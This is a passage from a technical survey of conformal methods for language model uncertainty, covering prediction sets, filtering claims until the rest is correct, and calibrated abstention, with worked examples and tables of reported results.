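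Some methods avoid the problem of missing correct answers only during evaluation. Several calibrate only on questions for which the model produced a correct sample. Wang and colleagues' COPU adds the reference answer to the candidates whenever sampling misses it. This is possible on a benchmark but not in real use, where the correct answer is unknown, so COPU's coverage at low error rates does not carry over to real questions.

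### Predicting which questions have a correct sample

Azizi calls a question matchable if at least one semantic class among the samples matches the reference answer. The share of matchable questions is one minus the minimum achievable risk, so coverage cannot exceed this share.

Azizi tested this limit with three models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on six datasets, taking 50 samples per question and aiming for 90% coverage. In 16 of the 18 combinations, measured coverage equaled the share of test questions with at least one correct sample. For Gemma-4-E4B on SimpleQA, both were 21%. In most combinations, more than 10% of the questions had no correct sample, which raised the threshold so much that the sets included nearly every class the model had produced.

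A small set can be misleading in this situation. Qwen3-8B's sets averaged 1.8 classes on both SimpleQA and TriviaQA, but coverage was 37% on SimpleQA and 81% on TriviaQA. On SimpleQA, the model often gave only one or two different answers, all of them wrong. Li and colleagues suggest using average set size to measure uncertainty, but only when the target is achievable.

If an engineer calibrates only on matchable questions, coverage is at least 1 − α among new matchable questions. A user cannot tell which questions these are, though. Azizi therefore trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether a correct sample will appear. Let ρ be the share of unmatchable questions among those that the classifier predicts to be matchable. If the engineer calibrates on the predicted group, coverage within that group satisfies

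1 − α − ρ ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − ρ.

The upper bound holds because the sets always miss on unmatchable questions. For the lower bound, the method gives unmatchable questions the worst possible score and calibrates as usual. A new question in the group then scores within the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. Some questions that score within the threshold may still be unmatchable, but they make up at most a share ρ of the group. With α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.15, coverage is between 75% and 85%. The bounds hold even if the classifier is inaccurate, but its errors determine how useful they are.

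Averaged over 78 evaluations, coverage was 0.74 in the predicted group and 0.65 overall. This nine-point difference is between different sets of questions, because the classifier left out many that it expected the model to get wrong. The classifier was only moderately accurate, with an average AUROC of 0.67. On PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known subjects, 19 of 20 evaluations failed Azizi's check of whether coverage in the group was close enough to the target.

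The larger model increased the share of matchable questions only slightly, from 61% with Qwen3-8B to 66% with Qwen3-32B. On SimpleQA, the share was only 37% with the larger model.

### Rejecting targets that are out of reach

*SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) handles the minimum achievable error rate by rejecting targets that sampling cannot meet. For each number of samples up to a maximum, it counts the calibration questions for which no sampled answer is correct and calculates a Clopper–Pearson bound from that count. The bound is the highest true failure rate that would still have at least a δ probability of producing so few failures. SAFER uses the smallest number of samples whose bound is at most the target error rate α, and abstains if even the maximum is not enough.

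With 30 failures among 99 questions and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.39, so SAFER accepts only values of α at or above that, while the rule of Li and colleagues accepts 0.31. The extra margin protects against calibration sets that happen to contain unusually few failures. If the true minimum failure rate is 35%, SAFER will accept a target of 31% for at most 5% of calibration sets. SAFER also needs no correction for trying many different numbers of samples, because drawing more samples cannot increase the number of failures.

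SAFER abstains on the task as a whole. If a user asks for a 5% error rate and the model cannot achieve it within the permitted number of samples, SAFER returns no sets. Otherwise, it returns a set for every question but does not indicate which sets lack a correct answer.

A second stage removes doubtful answers from the samples. It uses conformal risk control, calibrated on questions with at least one correct sample, to limit the chance of removing all the correct answers to β. If the first stage fails with a probability of at most α, the total error rate is at most

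α + β − αβ.

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, this is 14.5%. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the measured error rate was 13.2%. Filtering with β = 0.1 reduced the average set size from 7.9 to 5.5 answers.

The paper states that the combined bound holds for at least 95% of calibration sets, but the guarantees of its two stages don't support this. The first stage has a guarantee of this kind, but the second uses conformal risk control, which limits the error rate only on average over calibration sets. The results are consistent with this weaker guarantee. With α and β both at 0.05, the bound is 9.75%. OpenChat-3.5 had an average error rate of 8.9% on TriviaQA with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so a fair number of splits probably exceeded the bound. Part of this variation comes from the test questions rather than the calibration sets.

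TRON, an earlier system, does not account for the minimum and chooses the number of samples using only questions that have a correct sample. In the experiments, its error rate with OpenChat-3.5 on TriviaQA was above 6% at α = 0.03, while SAFER stayed within the limit.

### Estimating the answers not yet seen

In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues make every coverage target achievable with a method called CPQ. It can add the label "Everything Else" to a set, meaning that the correct answer may be one the model has not produced. A set with this label always counts as covering the correct answer, so the aim is to reach the target while adding the label as rarely as possible.

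To decide when the label is necessary, CPQ estimates the missing mass, which is the total probability of answers that have not yet appeared among the samples. The Good–Turing estimate of this quantity is

N₁ / t,

where N₁ is the number of semantic classes that appear exactly once among t samples. The monofact rate applies the same idea to facts in training data. If ten samples split into classes of 6, 2, 1 and 1, the estimated missing mass is 2/10, or 20%.

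Noorani and colleagues estimate that another sample would reduce the missing mass by 2N₂/t², where N₂ is the number of classes that appear exactly twice. In the example, this is 2/100, or two percentage points. CPQ keeps sampling while the expected reduction is large enough, and sets the cut-off so that the average number of samples stays within a budget. If ten samples produce ten different answers, the estimated missing mass is 100% but the expected reduction is zero. CPQ then stops, because the model could keep producing new answers for a long time.

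To build the set, CPQ gives each sampled answer a score of one minus its estimated probability, and gives the label a score of two minus the missing mass. It then sets the threshold with split conformal prediction. Sampled answers score at most 1 and the label scores at least 1, so the label enters a set only after all the sampled answers. With the 6–2–1–1 split, the label scores 1.8. With ten different answers, it scores 1 and is much more likely to enter.

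Noorani and colleagues compared CPQ with conformal language modeling on three sets of reasoning problems, using the same average number of samples for both methods. They added the label to conformal language modeling, which originally lacked it. The table shows the share of answer sets that contained the label.

| Problems | Target coverage | Conformal language modeling | CPQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric shapes | 60% | 40% | 7% |
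| GSM8K | 95% | 70% | 16% |
| Dates | 70% | 32% | 25% |

CPQ's sets were more informative in this sense on all three datasets, although they included more of the sampled answers because they used the label less often. Each dataset had only 250 to 300 problems, and results varied widely between random splits. On GSM8K, CPQ's 16% had a standard deviation of 14 points.

The Good–Turing estimate describes the answers a model might still produce, not whether one of the answers it has already given is correct. The two are the same only if the model's distribution matches that of the correct answers, which Noorani and colleagues assume when they derive the method. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the estimated missing mass is zero. The coverage guarantee holds even if the distributions do not match, because the conformal threshold adjusts for errors in the estimate. But if the estimate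 is poor, CPQ must add the label to many sets that do not need it.

Azizi's tests suggest that this happens often. They compared four ways to decide when a set needs such a label, using 50 samples per question and a coverage target of 90%. One is a trained detector, which learned from labelled examples to recognize questions for which no sample is correct. Another is an entropy rule, which measures the spread of answers to each of five paraphrases of a question and takes the average.

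| Rule | AUROC | Sets with the label | Labelled sets without a correct answer | Coverage, counting the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detector | 0.78 | 46% | 57% | 92% |
| Entropy | 0.70 | 51% | 48% | 92% |
| Good–Turing | 0.55 | 88% | 37% | 99% |
| CPQ's calibration step | – | 85% | 38% | 99% |

The Good–Turing estimate was barely better than chance, and both rules that rely on it labelled most sets. Azizi did not use CPQ's method for deciding how many samples to take, so the test does not cover the whole system. The test also used different questions, more of them about obscure facts, where models tend to repeat their errors. The trained detector did best but still labelled many sets that contained a correct answer.

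A coverage figure that counts labelled sets as covered means little without the share of sets that are labelled, since a system that always adds the label has 100% coverage. However, if 65% of questions have a correct sample and the target is 90% coverage, even a perfect detector must label at least 25% of the sets.

### A more general framework

*Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends conformal risk control to any output that a system selects from a series of generations using a single threshold. The output can be a set of answers, a single image, or the point at which a chatbot stops asking clarifying questions. A more cautious threshold no longer has to improve every output, as long as it improves outputs in expectation. The most cautious setting must still always meet the target, so the researchers add an "Abstain" option that counts as success, much like the label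 in CPQ.

On TriviaQA with LLaMA-13B, Conf-Gen returned fewer answers than conformal language modeling for most coverage targets. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues attribute this to Conf-Gen calibrating one threshold instead of several. The guarantees may also explain part of the difference, because Conf-Gen only has to reach the target on average over calibration sets, while conformal language modeling has to reach it for 95% of them and therefore needs a larger safety margin.

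## Removing doubtful claims until the rest is correct

When a prediction set has several candidates, the user must work out which one is correct, and in longer texts every candidate may mix true and false statements. Conformal factuality, which Mohri and Hashimoto introduced in 2024, instead produces a single answer by deleting doubtful statements from the model's output until everything that remains is correct with probability at least 1 − α.

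### Correctness as coverage

The method is a form of split conformal prediction, although it never produces a visible prediction set. Mohri and Hashimoto treat an answer y as standing for the set of all statements that entail it,

E(y) = {y′ : y′ entails y}.

Let y* be the truth about the question, such as everything in a reference text. The answer y is correct exactly when y* entails it, that is, when y* is in E(y). A guarantee that E(y) contains y* is therefore also a guarantee that y is correct.

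If the question is when the Titanic sank, the set for "in 1912" contains every statement that puts the sinking in that year, including "on 14 April 1912" and the truth, "on 15 April 1912". The set for "on 14 April 1912" is smaller and doesn't contain the truth. An answer that makes no claim has the largest set, because every statement entails it. Making an answer less specific enlarges its set, much as a looser threshold adds labels to a classifier's prediction set. Nobody has to list these sets, because checking the answer against the truth is enough.

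### The algorithm

The theory allows any way of making an answer less specific, including rewording it. Mohri and Hashimoto chose to delete parts of it:

1. A language model splits each answer into subclaims, single statements that someone can check.
2. A scoring function gives each subclaim a number, here between 0 and 1, which should be higher for claims that are more likely to be true.
3. People label every subclaim in the n calibration answers as correct or incorrect. An answer's lowest safe threshold is the highest score of any incorrect subclaim in it, or zero if there is none. Keeping only the subclaims that score above this threshold, or above any higher one, leaves no errors.
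4. The engineer sorts the n safe thresholds from smallest to largest and takes the one at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as q̂.
5. For a new question, the system deletes every subclaim with a score of q̂ or less, and a language model merges the rest into a readable text.

Suppose nine calibration answers have lowest safe thresholds of 0, 0.12, 0.21, 0.30, 0.38, 0.47, 0.55, 0.68 and 0.90. The first answer contains no errors, while the last contains a false subclaim that scored 0.90. With α = 0.2, the rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q̂ is the 8th smallest threshold, 0.68. The table applies this threshold, and those for two other values of α, to an invented answer about the Titanic.

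| Subclaim | Score | Correct | α = 0.3 (q̂ = 0.55) | α = 0.2 (q̂ = 0.68) | α = 0.1 (q̂ = 0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It sank in April 1912 | 0.97 | Yes | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Its builders were in Belfast | 0.94 | Yes | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| It was on its first voyage | 0.85 | Yes | Kept | Kept | Deleted |
| It carried 20 lifeboats | 0.60 | Yes | Kept | Deleted | Deleted |
| It set out from Liverpool | 0.52 | No | Deleted | Deleted | Deleted |

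At α = 0.2, the filter removes the false claim about Liverpool (the ship left from Southampton), but also the correct one about the lifeboats. For any α below 0.1, nine questions are too few to set a threshold, so the system has to delete every claim.

The proof is the same as for split conformal prediction, with the lowest safe threshold as the score. If the questions are exchangeable, the new answer's lowest safe threshold is at most q̂ with probability 80%, in which case every subclaim the system keeps is correct. The other 20% of answers contain one or more false claims.

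Strictly, the guarantee applies to the list of subclaims. It extends to the merged text only if the language model neither adds nor drops a claim when merging them. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing the list next to the text so that users can check that the two match.

With a poor scoring function, the guarantee still holds, but the filter deletes more true claims. The most successful score in the experiments was frequency, which counts how many of five additional sampled answers to the same question support the subclaim. Like semantic entropy, this score fails on errors that a model repeats, because a false claim that appears in all five samples gets the highest possible score. When more than a fraction α of the calibration answers contain such a claim, q̂ also equals the highest possible score, and the filter deletes everything unless another score breaks the ties.

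### The GPT-4 experiments

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced. They used 50 questions from each of three datasets: biographies from FActScore, Google searches from Natural Questions and competition problems from MATH. They labelled the subclaims themselves because they had found many mistakes in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. They counted a subclaim as correct if it was factual or subjective, and as incorrect if it was false or they could not verify it.

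Before filtering, only about 25% to 30% of the biographies were free of errors. The filter raised this to 80% while keeping about half of the subclaims. Most biographies lost roughly half of their content, so the filter didn't reach its target by emptying some and leaving the others intact. A journalist's biography, for example, lost the date and place of birth and a statement about award nominations, but kept the account of the journalist's career.

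On the other two datasets, Natural Questions and MATH, about three quarters of the answers were fully correct before filtering. The filter could raise this share by about 15 percentage points by deleting about a quarter of the subclaims on Natural Questions and about a tenth on MATH. The researchers also tried a weaker guarantee that allows some errors, such as requiring only 70% of the remaining claims in a biography to be correct, but this preserved few additional claims.

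To check the main guarantee, they split each dataset in half 1,000 times, setting the threshold on 25 questions and testing it on the other 25. The share of fully correct answers averaged close to the target, but its standard deviation across splits was about 0.09, so a system aiming for 80% could easily end up at 70% or 90%. With so few questions, chance alone would produce roughly this much variation. At α = 0.2, about half of the variance comes from the calibration sample and the rest from the test sample.

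### Thresholds that vary with the question

The guarantee is marginal, so it can hold overall while some topics have far more errors than others. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* measured this on eight subjects, with 300 texts for each and a target of 80% fully correct texts. With a single threshold for all subjects, 88% of the filtered texts that Gemma-3 12B wrote about films were fully correct, but only 65% of those about artworks were. Calibrating each subject separately brought the average over 100 random splits to within one percentage point of the target for all eight. But separate calibration doesn't work for groups that overlap.

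Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, handle overlapping groups by using quantile regression to fit the threshold as a function of the question's features. Let r be the amount by which an answer's lowest safe threshold exceeds the fitted one. The loss is (1 − α) · r if r is positive and α · |r| if it is negative. At α = 0.1, a fitted threshold that is too low adds nine times as much to the loss as one that is too high by the same amount. If the threshold is the same for all questions, the loss is smallest when about 90% of the lowest safe thresholds are at or below it, as in the original method. Adding a feature for each group lets the threshold differ between groups.

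To make the guarantee exact for small samples, the method includes the new question in the regression. Its safe threshold is unknown, so the method tries out possible values and uses the largest one that does not exceed the fitted threshold. After a small random adjustment, this gives

P(the filtered answer is correct | X ∈ G) = 1 − α for every group G,

where X stands for the features of the new question.

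The researchers tested this on 8,516 biographies by GPT-3.5-Turbo, grouped by how many people had viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. The original method's error rate varied with the subject's popularity, while the new method's stayed close to the target in every group. The scores were too weakly related to the truth to give a useful guarantee of no false claims, so the researchers counted a biography as acceptable if it had up to three.

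The method in the 2026 paper on adaptive conformal prediction needs no groups. It turns each question into an embedding and trains a small neural network to predict how strict the threshold should be. It then divides all scores by this prediction and applies split conformal prediction to a separate part of the calibration data. The marginal guarantee holds even if the network predicts badly, but accuracy within each subject depends on how well it predicts.

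Across the 100 splits, the average deviation from the target within a subject fell from 6.5 to 0.9 percentage points for Gemma-3 12B and from 3.6 to 0.9 for Mistral 7B. Cherian and colleagues' method, which had access to the subjects, deviated by 2.1 and 1.6 points, respectively, because it was slightly too cautious.

The adaptive results also varied more from split to split, which matters because an engineer calibrates only once. Combining the published averages and standard deviations gives the typical distance from the target in a single split. With the adaptive method, this distance fell from 7.7 to 5.9 points for Gemma-3 12B but rose slightly for Mistral 7B, from 5.4 to 5.8.

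### Better scores and adjustable guarantees

A better threshold cannot make up for scores that barely separate true claims from false ones. Cherian and colleagues therefore combine four scores, including frequency, the model's own rating of the claim and the claim's position in the answer. They choose the weights to keep as many claims as possible after calibration. To do this, they need to calculate how the threshold changes with the weights, which they show is possible under mild conditions.

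They tested the combined score on about 4,300 medical questions answered by GPT-3.5-Turbo. At α = 0.1, the filter kept 39% of the subclaims, compared with 24% when it used frequency alone. GPT-3.5-Turbo also labeled each subclaim by judging whether a reference answer supported it, and language models had written many of the references. The guarantee therefore concerns agreement with those references, as judged by the model that wrote the answers.

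Even 39% may be too little to be useful, so they also propose letting the error rate α vary by question. The system estimates the smallest α at which the filter would keep at least 70% of the subclaims and reports the corresponding probability to the user. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee allowed the system to keep almost all of it.

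Let p(X) = 1 − α(X) be the probability that the system reports. For groups G and intervals I chosen in advance, the method guarantees that

P(the filtered answer is correct | p(X) ∈ I, X ∈ G) = E[p(X) | p(X) ∈ I, X ∈ G].

Among the questions in a group for which the system reports a probability between 70% and 80%, between 70% and 80% of the answers are fully correct. This is ordinary calibration, applied to whole answers. In the medical experiment, the reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the measured results well. But a user who reads that an answer has a 63% chance of being free of errors still doesn't know which statement to doubt.

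### Chains of reasoning

In a calculation or proof, a step may make sense only together with earlier ones. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem about points on a line. The model writes the slope in two ways, sets the two expressions equal and later makes an arithmetic error. The original filter removes the error, but it also removes one of the two expressions. It keeps the step that sets them equal, so a reader can no longer tell what that step refers to.

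Coherent factuality, a stricter standard, requires every remaining step to follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the earlier steps that remain. GPT-4o draws a graph of which steps depend on which. The filter deletes doubtful steps together with all steps that depend on them, and the researchers calibrate its threshold on the answers that are left. Running the original filter first and then deleting any steps that have lost their support is simpler and also produces coherent answers, but it often deletes more than the target requires, because the calibration doesn't account for the second round of deletions.

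The guarantee holds even if the graph is poor, as long as people judge the filtered chains directly. Labelling individual steps takes less work but assumes that the graph is right. The researchers had only labels for individual steps on FELM, a second set of reasoning problems, and the results there did not fully meet the target.

The filter reached 90% coherent factuality on GPT-4's solutions to MATH problems while keeping close to 80% of the steps, and 85% coherent factuality while keeping nearly 90% of the steps. The researchers also asked the model to complete the filtered solutions. The table shows how often the completed solutions were wrong, compared with an error rate of 28% before filtering.

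| α | Completing coherent solutions | Completing solutions from the original filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 26% |
| 0.10 | 11% | 17% |
| 0.15 | 14% | 19% |

Coherent solutions were easier for the model to complete correctly, but the test used problems from the earlier GPT-4 experiments, which included only 50 from MATH. The approach also needs steps with a clear order. GPT-4o had difficulty drawing graphs for long solutions, and its graphs for biographies made no sense.

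Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, avoid the graph by keeping only the opening of a reasoning chain, up to the first step whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. The loss is 1 if this opening contains an error and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold can only lengthen the opening, so it never lowers the loss. Conformal risk control therefore applies.

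In one example, someone with 90 cards loses eight and buys 14. The model's third step gave the new total as 104 instead of 96. That step's risk score of 0.47 was above the threshold of 0.16, so the system kept only the first two steps. A model that continued from those two steps reached the right answer.

At α = 0.05, this method kept 82% of the steps on GSM8K, compared with 78% for a rule that accepts or rejects whole chains, though the confidence intervals overlap. A risk score with a higher AUROC on individual steps did not always lead to longer openings. One likely reason is that a false alarm on the second step discards nearly the whole chain, while one on the last step discards only that step.

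Scoring errors can also cause a filter that deletes dependent steps to remove many true claims. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026) report in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* that coherent filtering with hand-designed scores can remove up to 60% of true claims when α is below 0.1. They train a score on up to 30 features of each step, including its frequency and its place in the graph. During training, they replace the filter's yes-or-no decisions with gradual ones so they can calculate how each weight affects the number of true claims kept. They then use the trained score in the original filter, which preserves the guarantee.

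On 202 MATH problems solved by GPT-5-mini, the trained score met the target for α between 0.05 and 0.08 and kept 60% to 105% more steps than frequency did. The paper's headline gain of 141% is for α = 0.03, where the trained score kept an average of 1.8 out of 7.3 steps, compared with 0.7 for frequency, and narrowly missed the target. About 81% of the solutions contained no errors before filtering, so a user who accepts an error rate of 20% would not need a filter.

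One correct solution had 12 steps and used a technique that rarely appeared in the model's other samples. Frequency scoring rejected all 12 steps, while the trained score kept nine. For one of the nine, nearly 80% of the score came from the step's connections in the graph and its position in the chain, neither of which measures whether its content is true. Hittesdorf and colleagues acknowledge that the trained score may work less well on reasoning that is well structured but wrong.

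### Empty answers and usefulness

The guarantee limits errors in what the user sees, so a system can meet it by showing nothing. Chen and colleagues tested the filter on models that had received a reference text with enough information to answer the question, which makes an empty answer a clear failure. They propose four measures:

- The non-empty rate is the share of answers in which at least one subclaim remains.
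- Non-vacuous factuality is the share of non-empty answers that are fully correct.
- Sufficient correctness is the share of answers with enough correct information to resolve the question.
- Conditional sufficient correctness counts only questions for which the unfiltered answer was already sufficient. It shows how much useful content the filter removes, separately from what the model failed to write.

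Suppose a filter with a target of 90% returns 100 answers, of which 60 are empty, 30 are non-empty and correct, and 10 contain a false claim. The filter meets its target because 90 answers contain no false claims. But only 40% of the answers are non-empty, and only 75% of those are fully correct.

In the experiments, all scoring methods kept few true claims at high targets. Using a larger model to score the claims didn't reliably help. At α = 0.05, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters did as well in sufficient correctness as the 32-billion-parameter version on all three datasets. Numerical scores worked better than yes-or-no judgements, and averaging five scores improved results further. Asking the model to reason before scoring didn't consistently help.

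Small entailment models, which estimate whether the reference text supports a claim, matched or outperformed the language models' confidence scores on biographies. One of them, DeBERTa, has only 184 million parameters. Chen and colleagues' estimates of 4.9 × 10¹¹ operations for DeBERTa and 1.44 × 10¹³ for gpt-oss-20b imply that DeBERTa needs about 29 times less computation, although they write that the factor is over 100. The entailment models' performance depends on a good reference text, because without one a scorer has to rely on facts it learned in training, and a small entailment model has learned few.

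They also found that the guarantee can fail when calibration and test claims come from different models, but content is lost even when all of the guarantee's assumptions hold.

Document summaries need a limit on missing content instead. In *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025) select sentences from a document so that, with probability at least 1 − α, the summary keeps at least a chosen share of the important ones. A system can meet this guarantee by deleting nothing, so the researchers judge summaries by how much of the document they leave out. Applying this method to answers would require labels for which statements a user needs and which are true.

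### One shortened answer or several complete ones

Researchers disagree about whether a shortened answer or a set of complete answers is better for users. Mohri and Hashimoto argue that sets of texts are difficult to interpret and act on, whereas a system can give a single text directly to the user. Cherian and colleagues consider sets reasonable for some question-answering problems, but not for the wide range of other tasks people give language models.

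If each sampled biography independently has a 25% chance of being error-free, a set needs six of them to have at least an 80% chance of including an error-free one (1 − 0.75⁶ = 0.82). The user would then have to compare six texts, most of them with errors, without knowing which to trust. In the GPT-4 experiments, the filter reached 80% with a single text by removing about half of its claims.

Chen and colleagues point out that filtering removes false claims but cannot make an answer more useful, which is the argument for returning a set of candidate answers instead. If a model says only that the Titanic sank on 14 April 1912, deleting that false claim leaves the user with nothing. A set that also includes 15 April contains the correct date, and the user can look up which of the two is right. Sets therefore suit short answers and users who can check the candidates, such as a programmer who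 can run several versions of a function against the same tests. A patient cannot test several versions of medical advice this way.

The two approaches are also compatible. Quach and colleagues' method returns a set of complete texts and can separately select the sentences that are likely to be correct.

Both sides argue largely from examples like these, with little evidence from users. Rubin-Toles and colleagues came closest to testing how readable filtered answers are, but they used language models as the readers. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B graded filtered solutions as correct or incorrect, and made fewer mistakes on coherent solutions than on those from the original filter.

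## Deciding when to answer and when to abstain

When a short answer makes only one claim, deleting doubtful claims leaves either the whole answer or nothing, so the system either gives the answer or abstains by saying "I don't know". Under an abstention rule, the system answers if a confidence score reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. SAFER abstains on a whole task, but the rules in this section decide separately for each question.

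### Two error rates

Engineers can count the errors of such a system in two ways. One is the share of all questions that it answers wrongly. The other is the share of its given answers that are wrong, which equals the first rate divided by the answer rate. (Many papers call the answer rate "coverage", a different meaning from the one for prediction sets.)

The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly is easy to confuse with the share of its answers that are wrong. If a model answers 20% of questions and gets half of those wrong, it answers only 10% of all questions wrongly. It therefore meets a 10% limit on the first rate, even though half of the answers users see are wrong. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that the error rate among answered questions is more useful, because a user can see whether the system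 has answered.

The table shows both rates for an invented set of 100 questions.

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of given answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.50 | 70 | 14 | 14% | 20% |
| 0.80 | 40 | 4 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 10 | 3 | 3% | 30% |

Raising the threshold can never add a wrong answer, so the share of all questions answered wrongly cannot rise, but the error rate among the answers given can. When the threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the system withdraws 29 right answers and only one wrong one, and the error rate among its remaining answers triples. This can happen when a model is most confident about a misconception.

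With perfectly calibrated confidence, raising the threshold could not increase the second rate either. That rate would equal one minus the average confidence of the answers given, and removing the least confident answers cannot lower that average.

### Conformal abstention

In 2024, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues limited the share of all questions that a system answers wrongly, regardless of how many it answers. Their loss is 1 if the system gives a wrong answer, and 0 if it gives a right one or abstains. Conformal risk control applies because this loss never increases as the threshold for answering rises.

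Both confidence scores measure how much the model's answers agree. Gemini Pro gives one answer at temperature 0 and ten more at temperature 0.9. It then compares the first answer with each of the others, and the match count is the number that match. For the expected match count, the researchers ask the model in a single prompt how many of the ten match, then average the possible replies, weighted by the probability the model gives each. They compare both scores with the log-probability of the first answer.

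The experiments used 4,000 questions from Temporal Sequences, which asks when a person could have visited a place given their schedule that day, and 1,000 from TriviaQA. The table shows average results for the largest calibration sets, which had 3,200 questions for Temporal Sequences and 800 for TriviaQA. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

| Dataset and α | Score | Wrong, of all questions | Abstained | Wrong, of given answers |
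|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | Match count | 6.5% | 11.2% | 7.3% |
| | Expected match count | 8.2% | 11.7% | 9.3% |
| | Log-probability | 8.4% | 21.9% | 10.8% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Match count | 1.5% | 40.5% | 2.5% |
| | Expected match count | 3.5% | 33.1% | 5.2% |
| | Log-probability | 3.8% | 61.4% | 9.8% |
| TriviaQA, 20% | Match count | 13.4% | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| | Expected match count | 14.2% | 11.5% | 16.0% |
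| TriviaQA, 10% | Match count | 0% | 100% | – |
| | Expected match count | 7.1% | 65.3% | 20.5% |
| | Log-probability | 6.2% | 54.4% | 13.6% |

The share of all questions answered wrongly stayed within the limit in every row, at least according to the correctness check. Agreement worked much better than log-probability on Temporal Sequences, where many answers are long.

On TriviaQA, tightening the limit α from 20% to 10% with the expected match count made the system abstain on nearly two thirds of the questions, but the error rate among its answers rose from 16% to about 20%. Gemini Pro had roughly the same error rate when it answered almost everything. With the plain match count, the system abstained on every question at the 10% limit. Even answers with the highest possible score, ten matches out of ten, must have been wrong on about 10% of all questions or more, so only complete abstention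 met the limit.

The researchers also tried rules that are meant to hold for 95% of calibration sets instead of on average. With large calibration sets, most of these rules gave similar results. With small sets, some published figures don't match the stated formulas. For one rule, ten calibration questions are too few to certify any error rate below 34%, so the system should always have abstained at α = 10%, but it answered nearly every question on Temporal Sequences and got 12% wrong.

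### Limiting errors among given answers

To limit the second rate to α, a system needs an average loss of at most zero under the following scheme:

- a wrong answer counts 1 − α
- a right answer counts −α
- an abstention counts 0.

At α = 0.1, nine right answers therefore offset one wrong answer. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, explain why this loss is harder to control. Raising the threshold lowers the loss when it excludes a wrong answer but increases it when it excludes a right one. The loss is not monotone, so the standard proof of conformal risk control fails.

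*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points to another difficulty, which is that the number of answers the system gives is random. If a system answers only 5% of 1,000 calibration questions, the engineer has to estimate its error rate from about 50 answers.

Guarantees need a larger margin when the loss is not monotone. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* shows that when an engineer chooses among m thresholds using n calibration examples, the expected loss can exceed α by an amount on the order of √(log m / n). For 100 thresholds and 1,000 examples, this is about 0.07, up to a constant factor. For monotone losses, the correction is only 1/(n+1), or about 0.001.

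The margin can be smaller if the threshold is stable. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* studies the rule that picks the lowest threshold meeting the target on the calibration set. Let K be the largest number of places the threshold moves in the confidence ranking when the engineer leaves out any one example. For α up to one half, the argument gives

error rate among given answers ≤ α + 2(1 − α) · E[K] / ((n + 1) · r),

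where r is the answer rate. (The printed result omits r, but the loss averages over all questions, so the division is necessary.) With α = 0.1, n = 999 and an average K of 5, the extra term is 0.9 percentage points for a system that answers everything and 4.5 points for one that answers 20% of questions. Engineers can estimate K by resampling the calibration set. It is small if the error rate crosses α steeply as the threshold rises, and larger if the error rate hovers around α.

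Lin and Dong accept a weaker guarantee, which holds only in the limit of a very large calibration set. Their rule amounts to choosing the lowest threshold at which

(wrong answers + 1) / (given answers + 1) ≤ α,

provided that all higher candidate thresholds also pass. The candidates must stop before the answers run out, because at α = 0.15 no threshold with fewer than six given answers can pass.

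The rule was tested on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, at a target error rate of 15%. On CoQA, the models answered 46.2% of the questions, and 14.3% of those answers were wrong. On MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, they answered 58.7%, and 13.8% of those answers were wrong. With a more cautious rule based on a confidence bound, the share of questions answered was six to seven percentage points lower.

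*COIN* (2025) uses a more cautious rule. It calculates an upper confidence bound on the error rate among given answers, so that the limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set. With α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a threshold that leaves 100 given answers, an exact binomial bound allows four wrong answers, while Lin and Dong's rule allows nine. An engineer who tries many thresholds also needs to correct for the search or test them in a fixed order, as in Learn Then Test.

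Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, give the same kind of guarantee but count an answer as correct if it entails the reference answer. They found that requiring an exact match made the system far too cautious. Human entailment labels are expensive, so one version of the method also uses unlabeled answers. It predicts their labels and uses conformal prediction to limit how often those predictions are wrong.

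A better score lets a system answer more questions under the same risk limit. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) uses a "backward probe", a prompt that includes the proposed answer and a reasoning trace in reverse. The system accepts the proposed answer if the probe recovers a matching answer. When the system instead solved each question again three times, without the proposed answer or trace in the prompt, it accepted only about a third as many answers.

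### Selecting answers from a batch

If a system can collect many answers before releasing any, it can use conformal selection to choose which ones to release. This method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong answers among those selected. Researchers had applied it to hiring and drug discovery before *Conformal Alignment* (2024) adapted it to the outputs of language models and other large models.

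The method gives each new answer a p-value,

p = (1 + number of wrong calibration answers that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

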